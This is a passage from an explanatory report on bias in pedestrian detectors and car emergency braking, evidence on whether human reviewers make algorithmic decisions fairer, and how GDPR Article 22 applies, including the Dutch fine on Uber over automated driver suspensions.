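Darkness made detection worse for everyone and widened the gap between men and women. By day the detectors missed 17.2 percent of men and 17.3 percent of women. At night they missed 33.2 percent of men and 36.6 percent of women, and six of the eight detectors did significantly worse on women. Across all images the difference was 1.19 points, which was not significant. The detectors also did worse on women in low-contrast images, which suggests that faint outlines are part of the problem but does not explain why women's outlines are harder to find. At night the detectors missed 63.2 percent of children and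 37.7 percent of adults.

### A skin-tone figure that did not last

The first version of the study, from August 2023, reported that the detectors did worse on dark-skinned people than on light-skinned people by 7.52 percent, and the press repeated the figure. Later versions reported a gap of 0.44 percentage points in the opposite direction, with the detectors missing 30.2 percent of light-skinned pedestrians and 29.7 percent of dark-skinned pedestrians.

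Li and colleagues do not compare the new figures in their results with the old one, so the cause of the change is unclear. The introduction still lists significant bias by skin tone as the first finding, then gives the 0.44-point gap as part of the second. They appear to have recalculated their results and left some of the old text in place.

The new average is also less reassuring than it seems, because it combines two opposite patterns that nearly cancel out. The four general detectors missed light-skinned people more often, by 2.5 points on average, while the four specialised ones missed dark-skinned people more often, by 1.6 points. With a different choice of detectors, the average could have favoured either group. All the skin-tone labels came from one dataset, which included 789 dark-skinned pedestrians.

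*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work by Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, which used the same image collection, found 2.8 percent lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. Together, these results do not support a general claim that pedestrian detectors overlook dark-skinned people, though a particular model might. The finding about children is much firmer, since it held for every detector.

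### Posture and hidden legs

Khoshkdahan and colleagues also tested eight detectors, including some of the same ones, to see whether a person's posture affects detection. They used images of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities, in which annotators had already marked the position of each person's joints. From the joints, a program worked out whether the legs were together or apart and whether the elbows were bent. The annotations also recorded which way each person was facing and which joints were out of sight.

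With a moderate cut-off for the detector's confidence, the miss rate was 6.8 points higher for people with their legs together than for people with their legs apart, and 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than from behind. On average, a hidden ankle, knee or hip raised the miss rate by 21.1 points, a hidden joint in the arms or shoulders by 12.2 points, and a hidden eye, ear or nose by 4.7 points.

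The gaps were about the same for pedestrians who appeared larger, so size does not explain them. The gaps matter for safety because someone seen from the side is often crossing the road, and someone whose legs are hidden may be about to step out from behind a parked car.

No law protects people who stand with their legs together, but they are the kind of group created by software that Zuiderveen Borgesius described. Posture may also correlate with a protected trait such as age, since older people who take short steps may more often have an outline that is hard to detect. Neither study labelled older people or wheelchair users, so this is a guess.

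The researchers tested each detector on one still image at a time, so these miss rates are not the chance that a car will hit someone. A car tracks people across many images and often has radar as well, and a detector that misses someone in one image may find them in the next. But a system that regularly needs more images to find a child will regularly brake later for children. Carmakers also train their own models on their own data, so the gaps in cars on sale could be smaller or larger than these.

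### Cars on sale, after dark

The clearest sign of progress is in AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). AAA, an American motoring organisation, drove cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road at walking pace, in the dark, with no street lighting and the headlights dipped. In 2019, four models hit the dummy in all 16 runs without warning the driver or braking. In 2025, newer versions of the same models avoided it in 12 of 20 runs.

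AAA then dressed the dummy in the fluorescent, reflective shirt and trousers that road workers and emergency crews wear, and repeated the test. The table gives the number of night-time runs in which each car avoided the dummy.

| Car | 2019, ordinary clothes | 2025, ordinary clothes | 2025, high-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
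| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All four | 0 of 16 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The Accord neither warned nor braked in any of its five runs with the dummy in high-visibility clothing, although it had braked in three of five when the dummy wore ordinary clothes. It stopped every time in daylight, whatever the dummy wore. The totals across models showed no harm from high-visibility clothing. Five runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that an average across models can hide a complete failure in one of them. Even in daylight, the Tesla hit the dummy in ordinary clothes in two of five runs, after warning the driver but without applying its emergency brake.

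The insurers' research body IIHS had already found the same problem. Pedestrian braking has a negligible effect on dark roads, according to its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (2024), Kidd and Spivey tested whether brighter clothes or better lighting would help. They drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy dressed in black, in white, in a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips placed to highlight the movement of a walking body. They also varied the street lighting.

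The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of its trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent and the Subaru Forester in 2 percent. With the dummy in black and no street lighting, the CR-V did not slow on dipped headlights but slowed by 40 percent on full beam. The CX-5 slowed by 30 percent on dipped headlights and 68 percent on full beam. When the dummy wore reflective strips, neither car slowed. The Forester's single failure also involved reflective clothing, according to Motor1's *High-Visibility Clothes Are 'Invisible' to Autobrake Systems, Says IIHS*.

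IIHS's own night-time ratings had ranked these cars correctly but did not show how much they differed. AutoInformed's *high visibility clothing thwarts crash avoidance systems* reports that the Forester had the top grade, "superior", and the CR-V was rated "advanced". A buyer could reasonably have concluded from this that the CR-V usually stops for pedestrians in the dark.

The most recent test also covers children. In 2026 the German motoring club ADAC tested six current cars at night, and dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung* reports that all six stopped for an adult in a simple warning vest and detected a child in dark clothes. Almost all braked too late or not at all for an adult in standard reflective workwear, and for a child with reflective clothing and a school bag. Only the Mercedes CLA coped with the child in reflective clothing, and Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení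 má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí* reports that it still had trouble with the adult in workwear.

ADAC suspects that reflective strips near the ground confuse the software that classifies road users. The sensors seem a less likely cause, because the six cars included some with radar and some with cameras alone. If ADAC is right, carmakers could fix the problem in many cars with a software update.

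The result for children in dark clothes is less encouraging than it looks. According to Fakti.bg's *ADAC*, the club first found, for each car, a speed at which the car could still avoid a dummy without reflective clothing, and then used that speed throughout. This isolates the effect of clothing well, but much of the success with dark clothes follows from the choice of speed, so the test cannot show whether the cars detect children as early as adults.

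Official tests cover few kinds of people. AAA's dummy, an industry standard, has the build of an average man and is 1.80 m tall. The American rule uses an adult dummy of that type and a child dummy of about six or seven, but it uses the child dummy only in daylight tests, although Li and colleagues found the widest age gap at night. It has no dummy with a woman's build or in a wheelchair. In Europe, the crash-test programme Euro NCAP tests pedestrian braking at night and added many situations in 2026, but Auto.cz notes that it does not vary the clothing. Carmakers have a strong incentive to tune their software to the dummies regulators use to judge them.

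### What a late detection costs

A small delay in detection can turn a safe stop into an injury. Suppose a car travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) brakes at 8 m/s² and stops 1 m short of a pedestrian. If the software had detected the pedestrian 0.3 s later, the car would have travelled another 3.3 m before braking and needed 2.3 m more road than it had. It would have hit the pedestrian at √(2 × 8 × 2.3), or about 6.1 m/s (22 km/h).

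A delay of 0.3 s can easily occur. If the software updates its picture ten times a second, that is only three extra updates before it recognises a small or faint figure as a person.

AAA's night-time runs with the Malibu were similar to this example. When the car began braking 8.9 m from the dummy, it stopped 1.2 m short. In two other runs it began braking at 7.0 m and hit the dummy at 11 and 21 km/h. In another it began at 8.8 m but braked less hard and hit the dummy at 35 km/h. By day, with the dummy in the same clothes, the car always began braking at least 9.3 m away.

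### Why nobody notices

A rejected loan applicant at least learns of the refusal. When a car does not brake and the pedestrian jumps back in time, nobody receives any notice. The pedestrian does not know whether the car had automatic emergency braking, and the driver may assume that the software detected no danger.

If the car hits someone, the police mainly want to know what the driver did. Their report usually gives the injured person's age and sex, but seldom their skin tone or posture, or what the car's software had detected and when.

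Better crash reports would still omit the cases where automatic braking prevented a crash. To compare protection for children and adults, an investigator needs to know how many of each stepped in front of a car and were not hurt. The measure PARTS used for rear-end crashes does not help, because it does not show how many children were near the road. PARTS's estimate for everyone outside the vehicle is already imprecise, and a separate estimate for children would be even less precise.

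Only manufacturers could collect much of the missing information, because their cars' sensors recorded the approach. The UK Government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) sets out proposals for obtaining it from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an official advisory body. Companies would report how well their training data match the conditions in which their vehicles will drive. They would disclose where the software treats groups such as children or wheelchair users differently, and let outsiders examine emerging biases. A regulator would collect data on fairness as well as safety and could, in serious cases, withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. The Centre says this scrutiny will require companies' records of near misses as well as collisions.

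These proposals cover self-driving vehicles but not ordinary cars with emergency brakes, whose failures are just as hard to see. They also conflict with privacy. The Centre wants companies to blur the faces of passers-by as soon as a camera records them, which would remove some of the evidence needed to check skin tone. It recognises part of this problem, and suggests that looking for discrimination in collisions and near misses could be a lawful reason to process a trait such as a pedestrian's detected gender.

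### Who carries the risk

The threshold for braking affects how risk is shared between pedestrians and motorists, and also among pedestrians. Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their measurements with different cut-offs for the detector's confidence. In one detector, F2DNet, raising the cut-off from 0.25 to 0.75 increased the overall miss rate from 11 to 40 percent and widened the gap between people with their legs together and people with their legs apart from 2.9 to 10.8 percentage points. In some other detectors that gap hardly changed. Where it does widen, a carmaker that raises the threshold to spare its customers false alarms takes the most protection from the people its software already detects least well.

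At town speeds there is a good case for accepting the extra false alarms that a lower threshold brings, because seat belts and bodywork protect the people in the braking car and the car behind, while a pedestrian has neither. A motorcyclist behind, however, is nearly as exposed as the pedestrian. The case is weaker on a motorway, where pedestrians are rare and a needless stop can cause a serious crash. Consent is another reason to favour the pedestrian, who had no say in the car's settings, although the following driver had none either. The occupants at least chose to travel in the car. Pedestrians also cannot choose which car they meet, and in Kidd and Spivey's trial the results for a Forester and a CR-V differed by 82 percentage points.

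Another way to cut the risk is to make pedestrians easier to detect, for example with a transmitter that cars can pick up. The Centre advises companies never to require vulnerable road users to wear or carry anything for this purpose, because protecting them is the company's job. If people choose to use such a device, companies should not ignore the extra safety it offers. Although a cheap transmitter might save lives sooner than better software would, a voluntary device can become expected once insurers start to ask why an injured person did not have it. The people least likely to carry it would include small children and visitors.

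Families already face a version of this problem with reflective clothing. ADAC still advises parents to send their children to school in it, because being visible to human drivers outweighs the risk that an emergency brake will fail. Suppose emergency brakes save a certain share of the children in dark clothes whom drivers fail to notice, but none of those in reflective clothes. Reflective clothing is then safer only if it reduces drivers' failures by more than that share. If brakes have a negligible effect on dark roads, as IIHS found, almost any improvement in drivers' attention is enough, and ADAC's advice is sound. If brakes come to prevent 60 percent of these crashes, as in AAA's track runs, but still miss reflective clothes, the clothing would have to prevent more than 60 percent of drivers' failures, which it could not do if most of those drivers were asleep or looking at a phone.

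## Did having a person in the loop make decisions fairer?

How much is lost when a machine replaces a person depends on what the person contributed. Many laws and official policies assume that people contribute a lot, and let a public body use an algorithm only if somebody checks its output or makes the final decision.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals for risk-scoring tools. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. The policies rarely cite evidence that having a person present at the moment of decision protects anyone. Those that mention research on how people work with algorithms usually warn that people rely too much on the algorithms.

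Green argues that most of the evidence contradicts the assumption, because people generally fail to correct algorithms and often make their results worse. Requiring a human check can then do harm by making a flawed algorithm look safe and shifting the blame for errors from the agency's leaders and the supplier to junior staff. Part of the difficulty is that supervising an algorithm is harder than making the decision oneself. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions. Green would require agencies to show evidence that a human check works, and to win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. Green also argues that if officials trust an algorithm only when people correct it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

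Testing this argument requires two comparisons that are easy to confuse. Comparing people who have an algorithm's advice with people who don't shows whether the advice helps. To learn what would be lost by removing the person, researchers have to compare people who have the advice with the algorithm alone.

### Predicting who will return to court

Many American courts give judges a score for the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released before trial. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, made both comparisons using a model built from the records of real defendants whom courts had released, so that the outcome was known. The model used the defendant's age, the type of offence, earlier failures to appear in court, and the numbers of past arrests and convictions.

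They then recruited 554 people through a website for small paid tasks. Each estimated the risk for 25 defendants, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Everyone saw the facts the model used, plus the defendant's race and sex, and a randomly chosen group also saw the model's prediction. More accurate answers earned more money. The score for each answer was

1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was rearrested, and 0 otherwise. A false alarm here is a defendant who did neither but whom the prediction put on the wrong side of a 50 percent cut-off.

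| Who predicted | Average score | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People shown the model's prediction | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

A person who answered 50 percent every time would score 0.75, and people working without the model's prediction scored barely higher. Seeing the prediction helped, but 64 percent of those who saw it did worse over their 25 cases than if they had copied it, and only 24 percent did better. Participants' ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on their cases, and the more confident participants did worse.

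To see whether advice affected defendants of different races equally, Green and Chen measured the model's influence on each case:

influence = (average with the model − average without it) ÷ (model's prediction − average without it)

The model's influence is how far people's average prediction moves toward the model's when they see it, as a share of the gap between the two. If people alone average 30 percent, the model predicts 50 percent, and people who see the model's prediction average 42 percent, the influence is 0.6. When the model's prediction was lower than people's own, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants. When it was higher, the influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants also went above the model's prediction for 30 percent of Black defendants and 22 percent of white defendants. One reason is that they reacted to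 past arrests and convictions, which the model had already counted. Black defendants had more of these on average.

The model still improved people's predictions about Black defendants. It closed about the same share of the accuracy gap between people alone and the model for both races, roughly 59 percent. The unequal reactions reduced this benefit. The participants were lay people reading short profiles, whereas a judge can question the defendant and hear a lawyer.

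A risk score can change how much weight people give to risk, as well as their estimate of it. In another experiment, with 2,140 lay people, those who saw a risk score in simulated bail decisions became more sensitive to risk, and the racial gap in detention grew by 1.9 percent. In simulated decisions about government loans, they became more cautious, which cut aid by 8.3 percent. Policies often rely on a reviewer to consider what a score leaves out, but a reviewer who has just read the score may give those other factors less weight.

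### What judges did with the scores

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in every decision about release before trial. Green and Chen recount that the tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90 percent of defendants. The actual share released this way rose only to 35 percent and then fell back towards its earlier level. Even at the peak, judges were harsher than the tool recommended for at least 55 percent of defendants.

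The analysis of Kentucky found no effect on racial disparities, but Green cites other American studies in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, so introducing scores widened the gap. It is also hard to call a judge's harshness a mistake in any single case, because nobody learns whether a detained person would have come back to court. Still, judges have used their power to override mostly against defendants, although the makers of these tools present it as a protection for them.

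The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on that power in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this circular, since a score that never changes a sentence has no use, and one that does raises the concerns that judges' discretion was meant to address.

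But a score could influence a judge without binding them, as a witness can. Green argues more convincingly that people often defer to a score without noticing, so a judge's assurance that it made no difference is weak evidence. In Green and Chen's experiment, however, participants could generally tell how strongly the model had influenced them.

### Recruiters and bankers

The European Commission's research centre tested professionals in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The study first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play the part of applicants for jobs and loans. They did timed sums and, in a separate game, received money and chose how much to return. The researchers then trained models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality,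 and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" models excluded both details.

Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. Some worked alone and others saw grades from one of the models. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers told those who saw the generic model's grades that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

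The warning made little difference, because the professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without a model, they favoured women. With the fair model they favoured neither sex, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also biased their choices against Italians. The professionals' own tastes influenced their choices about as much with a model as without one.

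The professionals did not follow either model closely. When a model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take a machine's advice algorithm aversion. The model's discrimination still influenced the professionals' choices, but they followed its advice too rarely to benefit from its accuracy.

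*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Commission's summary of the work, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well, but the second depends on what would have happened without the reviewers. A company that let the generic model choose would have followed its grades every time, so the reviewers probably reduced the model's discrimination without stopping it.

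Some people have followed a biased model much more closely. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, cites a study in which people choosing job candidates with advice from a race-biased AI picked the group it favoured up to 90 percent of the time. Without the AI, they chose candidates from each group at equal rates, so its advice made their decisions less fair. The 90 percent is a maximum, but together with the Commission's 55 percent it suggests that how closely people follow advice varies.

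### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads people to fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an omission error), or to act on the machine's wrong advice despite available evidence against it (a commission error).

Police have made commission errors when using facial recognition. Green reports that officers in London judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man based on a match that was plainly wrong. The city's police chief has said that the system is wrong 96 percent of the time, so its users must reject about 24 matches for every one they accept. Training and explicit instructions to check reduce automation bias in some respects, but studies have found that it persists.

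Some of this inattention is easy to understand. If a system is right in 98 cases out of 100, a reviewer who checks every case carefully will find nothing to correct in 98 of them, and will probably start to check less carefully. Reviewers also lose some of the skill they need, because they get less practice when they no longer make the decisions themselves.

Wagner's signs of a real reviewer include qualifications and authority. Drawing on earlier research, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adds that reviewers need control over their own conduct (they must not be exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. The researchers asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of student tests. Each had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this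 ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline answers or on the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make.

More time would not help a reviewer who has only the information the software has. Such a reviewer can improve on the software only by weighing the same facts better, and few of Green and Chen's participants managed that. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study were in this position, since they had the same details about each applicant as the model. Explaining the model's reasoning doesn't reliably help either, and in some studies that Green reviews, it made people trust wrong predictions more.

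Reviewers can also have less authority in practice than on paper. In follow-up interviews, some of the Commission's professionals described themselves as representatives of their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer advice on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

One promising change is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Green cites experiments in which this improved results. But the reviewer then does the whole job, which removes much of the saving that led the organisation to buy the software.

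Automation bias is especially hard to measure where the right answer is in dispute. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses this problem in recruitment, where the supplier may have designed the software to satisfy a statistical measure of fairness, but the reviewer must apply EU discrimination law. Courts applying that law have relied more on context than on statistics. A reviewer who approves a shortlist may therefore be right by one standard and wrong by the other.

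### Humanwashing

Organisations still advertise their human reviewers. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, use that word for mentioning a "human in the loop" to make a system look good without disclosing its drawbacks, by analogy with greenwashing. They trace the loop to Sheridan's work on remotely controlled machines, in which sensors sent information to a controller, the controller sent commands back to the machine, and a person could join that circuit. A loan decision has no such circuit, because its information comes from many places and the result does not usually return to them. People therefore cannot tell from the phrase "human in the loop" what the person sees, when they act or whether they change anything.

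*Humanwashing* advises asking, whenever the phrase appears, whether the person helps to train the system or to make its decisions. If the person helps to make decisions, it suggests also asking what effect they have and what evidence there is for it. The paper is an argument and does not measure how common the practice is. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, also warns that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes, and that organisations should not use one to deflect accountability.

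Wilson and colleagues also draw on a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred experiments. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did worse than that on decision tasks but better on creative tasks. Adding the AI improved results when the person was better than the AI, but adding the person worsened them when the AI was better.

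On that evidence, better software makes a human check less useful for accuracy. The standard is strict, though, because an organisation often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its software will do better. The review measured performance rather than fairness, and decisions can become more accurate on average without becoming fairer.

### Where people improved on the machine

Green acknowledges that people sometimes catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A model gives them a score for the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years. Staff overrode the tool in most cases where its score was wrong, and they were especially good at catching cases whose risk it had understated. They did so even though the county asks for a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides.

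Disparities between racial and socioeconomic groups were about the same after the county introduced the tool as before, so the score did not make its staff's decisions fairer. But the disparities were smaller than the score alone would have produced, because staff also used other information, so removing them would have made the decisions less fair.

The best recent evidence comes from *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), which studied 58,765 vacancies over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters there search a database of CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, a recommender system that ranks the CVs for each job has offered them 100 candidates before they start searching. They can look at the list or skip it.

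The study divided the rate at which women in the database were chosen by the rate for men. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a ratio of 0.8 means a woman was 80 percent as likely as a man to be chosen. For the recommender alone, Kaya and Bogers assumed that it contacted its own top candidates for each job, in the same number as the recruiter had.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
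|---|---|
| Recommender alone, all jobs | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list, then searched | 0.85 |

Recruiters decided when to look at the list, often based on the job's difficulty or industry. The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may therefore come from the kinds of job rather than the list. (The study's text gives this difference as 0.063, but its reported averages are 0.041 apart.) A sounder comparison uses only the 37,070 jobs for which recruiters looked at the list. The recommender's top candidates for those jobs had a ratio of 0.71, and the people recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.85.

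Recruiters did this without seeing names, photographs or gender, which Jobindex hides. Kaya and Bogers think the reason is attention, because the ratio was higher among the CVs recruiters opened than among those they saw, and higher still among the people they contacted. The ratio also varied from month to month, perhaps because recruiters spend less time on each job in busy periods. The recommender may have learned its preference from years when recruiters could still see names and photographs, and recruiters may since have partly lost that preference.

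The study has other limits. Kaya works for Jobindex, the company doesn't know who was eventually hired, and the ratio counts everyone in the database, qualified or not. Fairer lists did not get a worse response from candidates, which suggests the recruiters were not reaching parity by contacting unsuitable people.

Unlike most of the experimental reviewers, the Danish recruiters and the Allegheny staff could look beyond the machine's output, did the underlying work themselves, and were experienced in it. In a case study of bank lending, the Berlin research institute HIIG similarly called human judgement indispensable when an application is ambiguous. The study describes how lenders work but does not measure whether their judgement makes the results fairer.

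### Drivers at a crossing

Drivers are also people in the loop, and researchers have tested how evenly they treat pedestrians. In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015) had three Black men and three white men, all trained for the task, wait to cross a road in Portland, Oregon. Observers counted the passing cars and timed how long it took for a driver to yield. Over 88 trials involving 173 drivers, twice as many cars passed the Black men as the white men, and the Black men waited 32 percent longer.

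*Social Justice in the Crosswalk* (2015), published by the campaign group Seattle Neighborhood Greenways, reports a similar test in which Black men again waited longer than white men, and women waited less than men. According to NITC, an American transport research programme, an earlier study found that drivers yielded sooner to pedestrians who carried a cane.

The Portland experiment used only six pedestrians, so one man's way of standing at the kerb could have affected the result, though the agreement with Seattle makes this less likely. The bigger limitation is that the experiments measured yielding rather than emergency braking. A driver at a crossing has several seconds to decide whether to stop, and one who doesn't stop usually passes in front of the pedestrian without hitting them. None of these experiments shows that drivers brake later for a Black pedestrian already in the car's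 path.

They do show that a fair comparison cannot assume that drivers are impartial. Drivers seem to have a different weakness from the detectors that Li and colleagues tested, since they see the pedestrian and some decide not to stop. Replacing the driver could remove that prejudice but introduce the detectors' difficulty in detecting children.

### What there was to lose

With automatic emergency braking, pedestrians lose little of the fairness a driver could provide. The driver still decides whether to yield, and the software acts only when a crash is close and the driver has no time to treat people more fairly than the software does. In a self-driving car, the software also decides whether to yield. It could stop for every pedestrian it detects, but it would give someone with a cane extra time only if engineers had provided for it.

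For decisions made at a desk, the effect of removing the reviewer depends on what the reviewer can add. If the reviewer has only a score, the file that produced it and 15 seconds, the experiments give little reason to expect that removing them will make decisions less accurate or less fair. It may even make it harder for an agency to blame a junior employee for its software's mistakes.

The loss is greater where a person can learn something that the software cannot record. Suppose a benefits office stops payments to anyone who misses two appointments, and a claimant missed both because a flood had closed the only road. The software's designers may never have thought of floods, but an official can hear the explanation, believe it and restore the payment. An official can also take pity on someone whose excuse is poor.

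Officials with this freedom face what Green describes as a conflict between treating everyone by the same rules and responding to each person's circumstances. There is no objectively correct balance. Software with fixed rules favours consistency, which will help some claimants because officials do not make exceptions evenly. Kentucky's judges could have been more lenient than the score but were mostly harsher. Asked about their preferences, the Commission's German professionals favoured German applicants and the Italians favoured Italians. A claimant who shares the official's background or writes a good letter probably has a better chance of an exception. Automating such a decision ends this favouritism, but it also ends the exceptions that people deserved, unless the agency keeps someone who can consider them.

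## What does the law require when software decides about a person?

A claimant who lost benefits because a flood closed the road needs someone with the power to restore them. The European Union's law on how organisations use personal information, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to reach such a person in some cases. The main provision is Article 22 of the GDPR, formally titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Britain kept the article when it left the EU but replaced it in 2026.

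### Article 22, clause by clause

The article gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in 2023 that this is a prohibition, even though it reads like a right that someone has to claim. An organisation can therefore break it even if nobody objects. The prohibition applies only if a case meets all the conditions stated above.

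The word "decision" does little to narrow the article. The GDPR's preamble extends it to any "measure" that evaluates a person, and the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), took the same view in an opinion.

The word "solely" excludes more cases from Article 22. A decision still falls under the article if a person approves whatever the software produces, but not if a person really decides. In draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch authority argued that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when a case calls for it, according to PPC Land's trade-press report *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. An organisation can therefore avoid Article 22 by adding a genuine reviewer, even if that reviewer doesn't make the decisions fairer.

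The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect. Ending a benefit has a legal effect because it removes an entitlement. The preamble's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human involvement. Choosing which advertisement someone sees usually has neither kind of effect.

Software may still decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, it may not use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, unless the person explicitly consents to that use or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

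An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards, which the Court of Justice says must include at least the same rights. Article 22 puts a person at the point of decision when it forbids full automation, but where an exception applies, people have to ask for human intervention after the software has decided. PPC Land reports a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of this right.

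Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't set a standard of accuracy or require similar error rates for different groups, so a company can comply with it by having a person make the decisions, even if they are bad ones. Other parts of the GDPR require fair processing and accurate data, and the preamble calls for sound statistical methods and measures against discrimination.

### The Uber fine

Uber's software used to suspend drivers without human involvement. In 2020 a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on behalf of drivers to the CNIL, France's data protection regulator. The case went to the Dutch regulator because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. On 17 August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined the company €824,990,000. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, which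 brings the national regulators together, reports 171 complainants and incidents between 2018 and 2022.

Uber's software looked for signs of fraud, such as a detour that inflated the fare or a trip that a driver accepted without meaning to complete it. When it found them, it suspended the driver's account. Low customer ratings could also lead to suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent removal. The Dutch authority found that no human intervened in these decisions, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The effect on drivers was significant because those with blocked accounts could not earn through Uber. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation, which is a separate breach.

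Uber has appealed. It calls the fine disproportionate and says its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and it never automated a permanent deactivation. The authority says software did sometimes permanently remove drivers with low ratings. Nairametrics, a Nigerian business news site, reports that Uber told reporters it stopped the automatic fraud suspensions in 2021 and the deactivations based on ratings in 2022.

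The dispute over permanent deactivations is about facts, and records of what Uber's staff did in each case could settle it. The temporary suspensions are harder for Uber to defend, because drivers lose income even when a suspension is short. The exception for contracts applies only if the automated decision is necessary for Uber's agreement with the driver. Because Uber now uses human reviewers, it will find it difficult to show that deciding without them was necessary.

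Uber has a better argument about the size of the fine. It says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, which would make the fine about €6.5 million per driver. That count leaves out other years and everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud, and the authority has not published its own total. The authority based the fine on turnover. The maximum is 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85 percent of Uber's €44.5 billion in 2025. Basing fines on turnover makes sense if the aim is to deter large companies, but it means the number of people harmed has little effect on the amount.

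The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. Uber may never pay all of it. PPC Land cites an analysis from May 2026 which found that close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or were still being contested. As of October 2026, no court had ruled on Uber's appeal. The Swiss digital rights group PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for the drivers, who receive nothing from the fine.

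### When a score is already the decision

Uber both ran the software and suspended the drivers, but in lending, one company often calculates the score and another refuses the loan, so each can say that the other made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

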